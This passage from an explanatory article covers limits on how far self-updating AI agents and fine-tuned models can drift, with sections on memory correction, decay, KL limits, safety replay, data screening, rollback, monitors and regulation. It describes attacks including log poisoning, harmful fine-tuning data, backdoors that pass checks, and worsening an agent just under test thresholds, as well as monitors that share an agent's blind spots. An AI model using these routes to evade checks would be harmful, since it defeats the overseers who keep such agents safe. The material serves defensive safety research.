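*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that rewrite their own notes. Repeated summarising can turn "I like mild spicy food" into "likes spicy food" and then "loves very spicy food", until the agent recommends ghost pepper wings. The paper's framework, SSGM, therefore keeps two records: a working memory that the agent can rewrite, and a log of raw observations that it can only add to. Every N steps, a separate process corrects the working memory against the log.

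Their theorem assumes that each step adds an error of at most e, and that each correction leaves an error of at most some constant ρ. To prove it, write the number of steps so far as t = mN + r, where m is the number of corrections and r is less than N. Only the r steps since the last correction can have added new error, so

$$D_t \le \rho + r e < \rho + N e.$$

Without corrections, the same argument gives only $D_t \le te$, which grows with the length of the run. This upper bound doesn't show that an uncorrected memory drifts linearly. Lam and colleagues list linear drift as a hypothesis for others to test, and they report no experiments.

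Here, e has to be the most that a step can add to the distance from the truth, not the distance between one version and the next. The paper measures drift as one minus the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. On this scale, small changes in the same direction produce a total drift larger than the sum of their individual drifts. For example, a hundred rewrites that each turn the embedding by 0.01 radians in the same direction have a drift of 0.00005 each, but 0.46 together.

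The theorem also assumes that the corrections are sound, which is hard to ensure. The log contains whatever people told the agent, including lies, and Lam and colleagues distinguish it from the truth. If an attacker gets a false statement into the log, it will return after every correction, and nobody can delete it because the log only grows. If poisoned entries add 0.02 to ρ between corrections, ρ alone reaches the limit of 1 after 50 corrections. SSGM rejects new notes that contradict a set of protected facts, but it doesn't catch lies that contradict none of them.

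Restoring the released version avoids this problem, because nothing that happens after release can alter it, but the agent loses everything it has learned since then. At five chats a day, an assistant with N = 50 would forget its user every ten days.

Resets make testing faster but don't reduce the total number of interactions needed, which is 300 million either way. Without resets, testers need 300 clean histories of a million interactions each to conclude that at most 1% of histories would cross the limit. With a reset every 50 interactions, each history consists of 20,000 separate windows, and testers need about six million clean windows to reach the same conclusion, but they can run them all at the same time. This works only if the simulated users are realistic and what happens in one window doesn't affect the next. The second condition can fail with real attackers, because they remember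 what failed in the last window even though the agent doesn't.

Resets also help when e is large, but they do so by shortening the time the agent spends over the limit, not by making the first jump less likely. If each interaction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of pushing the agent over the limit in one jump, an agent that is reset every 50 interactions spends only about 0.25% of its time over the limit, while one that is never reset stays there after its first jump.

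### Letting old changes fade

Instead of erasing everything at intervals, a learning rule can shrink old changes a little at every step. If each update multiplies the existing drift by a factor k below 1 and then adds at most e, the newest interaction contributes up to e, the one before it ke, the one before that k²e, and so on. The sum has a ceiling:

$$D_t \le e\,(1 + k + k^2 + \dots + k^{t-1}) < \frac{e}{1-k}$$

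The table shows the ceiling for e = 0.01, along with how quickly the agent forgets.

| k | Ceiling on drift | Interactions until a change has half faded | Share of a change left after 100 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 7 | Almost 0% |
| 0.98 | 0.5 | 34 | 13% |
| 0.99 | 1 | 69 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 10 | 693 | 90% |

With k = 0.98, the ceiling is the same as for a reset every 50 interactions, but the agent never loses all its learning at once. The ceiling is very sensitive to k, and developers can't distinguish a pull of 1% per step from no pull using a short record. They therefore have to build k into the learning rule instead of estimating it from the agent's behaviour.

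*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) gives the equivalent result for continuous time, where drift settles around the push divided by the rate of recovery.

Mathematicians call an update rule a contraction if, whenever two copies of the system receive the same input, the distance between them shrinks to at most k times what it was, for some fixed k below 1. This must hold for every pair of starting states, so testing near one state isn't enough. In the earlier example with two resting levels, an attacker with pushes of 0.06 can move the agent past the boundary at 0.5, and it then ends up near 1. A tester who studied the agent only near zero would find k = 0.9 and wrongly conclude that this attacker could never get it past 0.6. The rule isn't a contraction at the boundary, because two copies at 0.499 and 0.5 move apart, to about 0.449 and 0.55.

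A true contraction would rule out both chaos and multiple attractors. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend contractive update rules as a design direction but don't test one on a language model.

The ceiling does not hold if the limit on inputs moves with the learner. That is why an adaptive attacker could move Kloft and Laskov's fixed-memory detector any distance, even though each update shrinks old changes by a factor of 1 − 1/n. An assistant that judges new requests by what it has recently accepted would have the same weakness.

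A contraction also doesn't guarantee that the system settles somewhere safe. If safety training is "elastic", a stronger pull would only return the model to its earlier, unsafe behaviour sooner.

### Limits on distance

Developers can also limit how much the model's answers change. A common measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two versions of the model give every answer the same probability and grows as those probabilities move further apart. Whether a KL limit gives a long-run bound depends on which version the developer compares the model with.

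Suppose each update has to stay within a divergence κ of the version just before it. A theorem in *MMLA* (2026), a proposal for agents that learn through memory, shows that after K such updates, the probability of any given kind of answer to a fixed prompt can have changed by at most

$$K\sqrt{\kappa/2}.$$

With κ = 0.0002, each update can change the probability by at most one percentage point. After 100 updates the bound reaches 100 points and no longer limits the change. *Noise Space Learning for VLA Adaptation* (2026), a paper on robot control, gives an example in which small steps add up because each update shifts a bell curve in the same direction. If each shift is 0.1 standard deviations, the divergence from the previous version is always 0.005, but the divergence from the original grows with the square of the number of updates and reaches 50 after 100 updates.

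If the developer always compares the model with the released version, the factor K disappears. A limit of κ = 0.02 then keeps the change within ten points after any number of updates, but only for prompts on which the limit is in force. *MMLA* warns that a limit measured on training data doesn't automatically cover situations the model hasn't met. For instance, a model with a backdoor can be almost identical to the released version on every prompt that anyone checks.

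### Replaying safety data

*Unforgotten Safety* compares distance limits with replay, which mixes some of the original safety training into each new round. The researchers safety-trained Llama-2-7B on 10,000 examples, then fine-tuned it on 5,000 maths problems after replacing some of them with harmful examples. The table shows the average attack success on three tests.

| Method | Clean data | 10% harmful | 20% harmful | 30% harmful |
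|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% | 84.8% |
| Distance limit (LwF) | 2.8% | 2.7% | 55.6% | 59.9% |
| Replay (DER) | 0.5% | 2.3% | 3.5% | 4.8% |

LwF penalises changes in the model's internal representation of the new training examples and needs no safety data. It collapsed between 10% and 20% harmful data. The exact point is uncertain because LwF's attack success in the main results is identical to the decimal for clean and 10% harmful data on all three tasks, which may be a copying error. Another distance limit, EWC, penalises changes to the weights that matter most for safety. It allowed 44.8% attack success even with clean data.

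DER stores harmful requests with the safe model's scores for each possible next token, and trains the new model to reproduce those scores. It needed only 250 stored examples, and reducing these to 50 raised attack success at 10% harmful data only from 2.3% to 3.5%. The model solved slightly fewer maths problems than after ordinary fine-tuning (22.0% against 24.8% with clean data). It also refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, compared with 1.3% after ordinary fine-tuning on the same poisoned data and 3.0% with LwF.

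These results are encouraging, but they cover a single round of fine-tuning, with three passes through the data. They don't show whether the remaining 2.3% would stay at that level or build up over a thousand rounds. Replay also protects only the behaviour that the stored examples cover, so an attacker could aim for a behaviour they leave out, such as subtly dishonest financial advice.

### Screening updates

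A screen tries to remove harmful data before the model learns from it. Looking for harmful words isn't enough, because innocent-looking examples can also weaken refusals. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates how training on each example would affect a simple safety score, the model's preference for starting its reply to a harmful request with "I" (as in "I can't") rather than "Sure". It calculates how the example would change the model's weights and how those changes would affect the score. An example is suspicious if it would lower the score.

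GradShield first fine-tunes the model on all the data and tests the result. If the model fails, GradShield removes the most suspicious examples and starts again from the original model. Scoring the examples takes about as long as one pass of training.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples raised the attack success rate of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 4% to 98%. With GradShield, the rate was 1%. The method also worked on examples that gave the model a new identity without containing anything openly harmful. For these, attack success was 75% without a defence, 29% with OpenAI's content filter and 1% with GradShield. GradShield did worse when 90% of the examples were harmful, with attack success still at 95% after one round of removal and 25% after two.

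Each of these tests covered a single fine-tuning job. Hu and colleagues also exclude backdoors and harmful text written in cipher, because both can pass the safety test that GradShield relies on. The number lists that secretly taught a model to answer in German suggest that a screen might miss a lot.

A screen slows drift without capping it. Suppose an attacker supplies 5% of an agent's interactions, the screen catches 99% of the hostile ones, and each one it misses adds 0.01 to the drift. Drift then grows by an average of 0.000005 per interaction and reaches the limit of 1 after 200,000 interactions, compared with 2,000 without the screen. Adding a pull that shrinks drift by 0.1% per interaction (k = 0.999) would cap the expected drift at 0.005. The worst case would still be 10, because if an attacker supplied every interaction and always passed the screen, only the pull would limit the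 drift.

### Pausing and rolling back

A developer can let the agent learn without restricting every update, and restore an earlier snapshot when an alarm goes off. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose such circuit-breakers, and would trigger them both when an agent gets worse and when a monitor can no longer predict how it will change. They also suggest "gated adaptation", which stops an agent from accumulating experience beyond the horizon over which forecasts are reliable.

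Suppose testers probe a snapshot every M interactions, raise the alarm if the drift score has reached A, and need R more interactions to stop the learning. If the probes are accurate, drift stays below

$$A + (M + R)\,e.$$

With A = 0.2, M = 20 and R = 10, the ceiling is 0.5, or 0.6 if the probes can read 0.1 too low. The formula again depends on e, so a single large jump can do damage before anybody responds.

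Testers should also measure drift from the released version. If they compare each snapshot only with the last one they approved, and their test can detect only changes of at least 3 points, an attacker can worsen the agent by 2 points between tests. After ten approvals, the agent is 20 points worse than the released version but has passed every test.

The snapshot the operator restores must also be clean. An operator who keeps daily copies for 30 days can't undo a hidden change that goes unnoticed for 40 days, since every remaining copy contains it. Permanently keeping a copy of the released version solves that problem, but restoring it erases everything the agent has learned since release. An attacker might also set off the alarm repeatedly so that the agent never keeps anything useful.

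An AI monitor may share the agent's blind spots. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested pairs of agents on 18,000 tasks, with one agent handing its work to the other. When both agents were copies of the same model, they both failed on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. Their failures overlapped significantly less when the second agent was a different model. Multiplying the failure rates of an agent and its monitor, as if their failures were independent, can therefore make the combination look far safer than it is.

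Restoring an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) tested a recovery module on agents that had strayed from their tasks in simulated apps. In one test, agents based on GPT-4o completed 35% or 45% of their tasks after recovery, depending on which model ran the module, compared with 42.5% when they hadn't strayed. But the module didn't carry out the commands that would reverse earlier actions, so it would not have reversed a payment or restored a deleted file. The study also dealt with agents that had lost track of their tasks, which is easier to spot than a change in values.

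### Whether the training method sets a bound

Some training methods might limit drift on their own. In October 2026, Sullivan and Koller proved a result of this kind about the text models write while reasoning (*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*). This text can become hard for people to follow, and Sullivan and Koller define "language drift" as its divergence from human language.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example texts. If the examples come from a fixed source and the model keeps getting better at predicting them, its drift from human language has a finite upper bound. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has no such bound. It rewards the model when a program confirms that the final answer is right, so the reasoning before it can turn into gibberish without lowering the reward.

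Sullivan and Koller trained three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school maths, and had other models guess the final answer from part of the reasoning. For Llama and Gemma, the reasoning was harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. For Qwen there was hardly any difference, perhaps because it could already solve many of the problems and mostly needed to learn to stop after giving its answer. These results show that reinforcement learning can make reasoning harder to follow, but not that it usually does.

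The result concerns language, not values, and does not show that supervised fine-tuning keeps a model's values safe. A finite bound can be very large, and a fixed source can consist of ten harmful examples. In a system that learns from its users, the source also keeps changing, and an attacker can help change it.

Most of the available evidence on harmful answers suggests the opposite. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared Qwen models before and after training on maths or code, using five sets of unsafe prompts. The share of harmful answers rose by about 25 percentage points on average after supervised fine-tuning and fell by about 3 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

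The second average obscures changes in individual models. On the largest set, a maths model's rate of harmful answers fell from 62.6% to 38.0%, while that of a 32-billion-parameter assistant, which is more like a released product, rose from 9.9% to 15.7%. Two versions of the assistant that other researchers trained with supervised fine-tuning reached 27.5% and 50.3%, so reinforcement learning increased harmful answers much less. But the coding models that Shao and colleagues let train themselves also earned checkable rewards, and they became clearly less safe.

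Cho and colleagues also prove that their kind of training leaves safety unchanged if an answer's chance of earning the reward is unrelated to whether it is safe. Otherwise, the change in safety is bounded by a measure of the model's distance from the starting model, and this bound can be very loose. In their experiments, the penalty for moving away from the starting model was so weak that an ideally trained model would produce almost nothing but correct answers. If half the starting model's answers were correct, the bound would allow safety to change by 100 percentage points. An attacker who can influence the reward can also make harmful answers earn it, so that reward and safety are no longer unrelated.

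### What the limits cost

The limits on the size or lifetime of a change apply equally to good and bad changes. After 100 interactions with k = 0.98, an agent has lost 87% of what it learned from an attacker and 87% of what it learned about its user's allergies. Lam and colleagues describe a similar problem with checking new notes against old ones. If a user moves house, a strict check may reject the new address because it contradicts the old one. Checking every note also slows the agent, although some checks could run while it is idle.

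Sullivan and Koller prove a general form of this trade-off. For any fixed limit on language drift, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. They don't show how much higher, and the difference could be tiny for many tasks. DeepSeek observed such a trade-off when it trained R1, since a reward for sticking to one language made the model's reasoning more readable but its results slightly worse.

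A limit interferes less with useful learning if it applies only to the behaviour that matters. Replay, for example, preserves the model's refusals and leaves it fairly free to learn maths. An agent with a memory store could similarly keep facts about its user indefinitely and reset its strategies every week. The separation would be imperfect, because in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, notes about harmless tasks made agents comply with more harmful requests.

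Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that an agent's own objectives also involve a trade-off. An agent that looks for novelty will visit states that testers would otherwise miss, but small differences may grow faster. An agent that avoids surprises is more stable, but it may settle into a bad habit that is hard to escape.

### How regulators treat systems that keep learning

These safeguards are voluntary unless a law requires them. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has rules for "high-risk" systems that continue to learn after release. Many systems for hiring, credit scoring and medical care are high-risk, but a general chatbot doesn't count as high-risk just because it learns.

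Article 15 of the Act requires developers to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence its later inputs. It also requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate. Under Article 43, a substantial modification of a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment, the check a system must pass before it goes on sale. Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

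The Act set August 2026 as the starting date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a similar arrangement for medical devices. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorise a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe the intended changes, explain how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assess their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. The guidance covers updates the software makes automatically as well as those people install.

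Both arrangements suit a learner whose drift has a known limit, because its developer can state in advance how far it may drift. They are harder to apply to an assistant that learns something different from every user. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a proposal by Vokinger and colleagues to run standardised tests on medical devices while they learn, but think this is infeasible for general-purpose systems. Neither law sets a figure for how far a system's behaviour may drift or how many interactions a test must cover, so the developer has to propose and justify both numbers.
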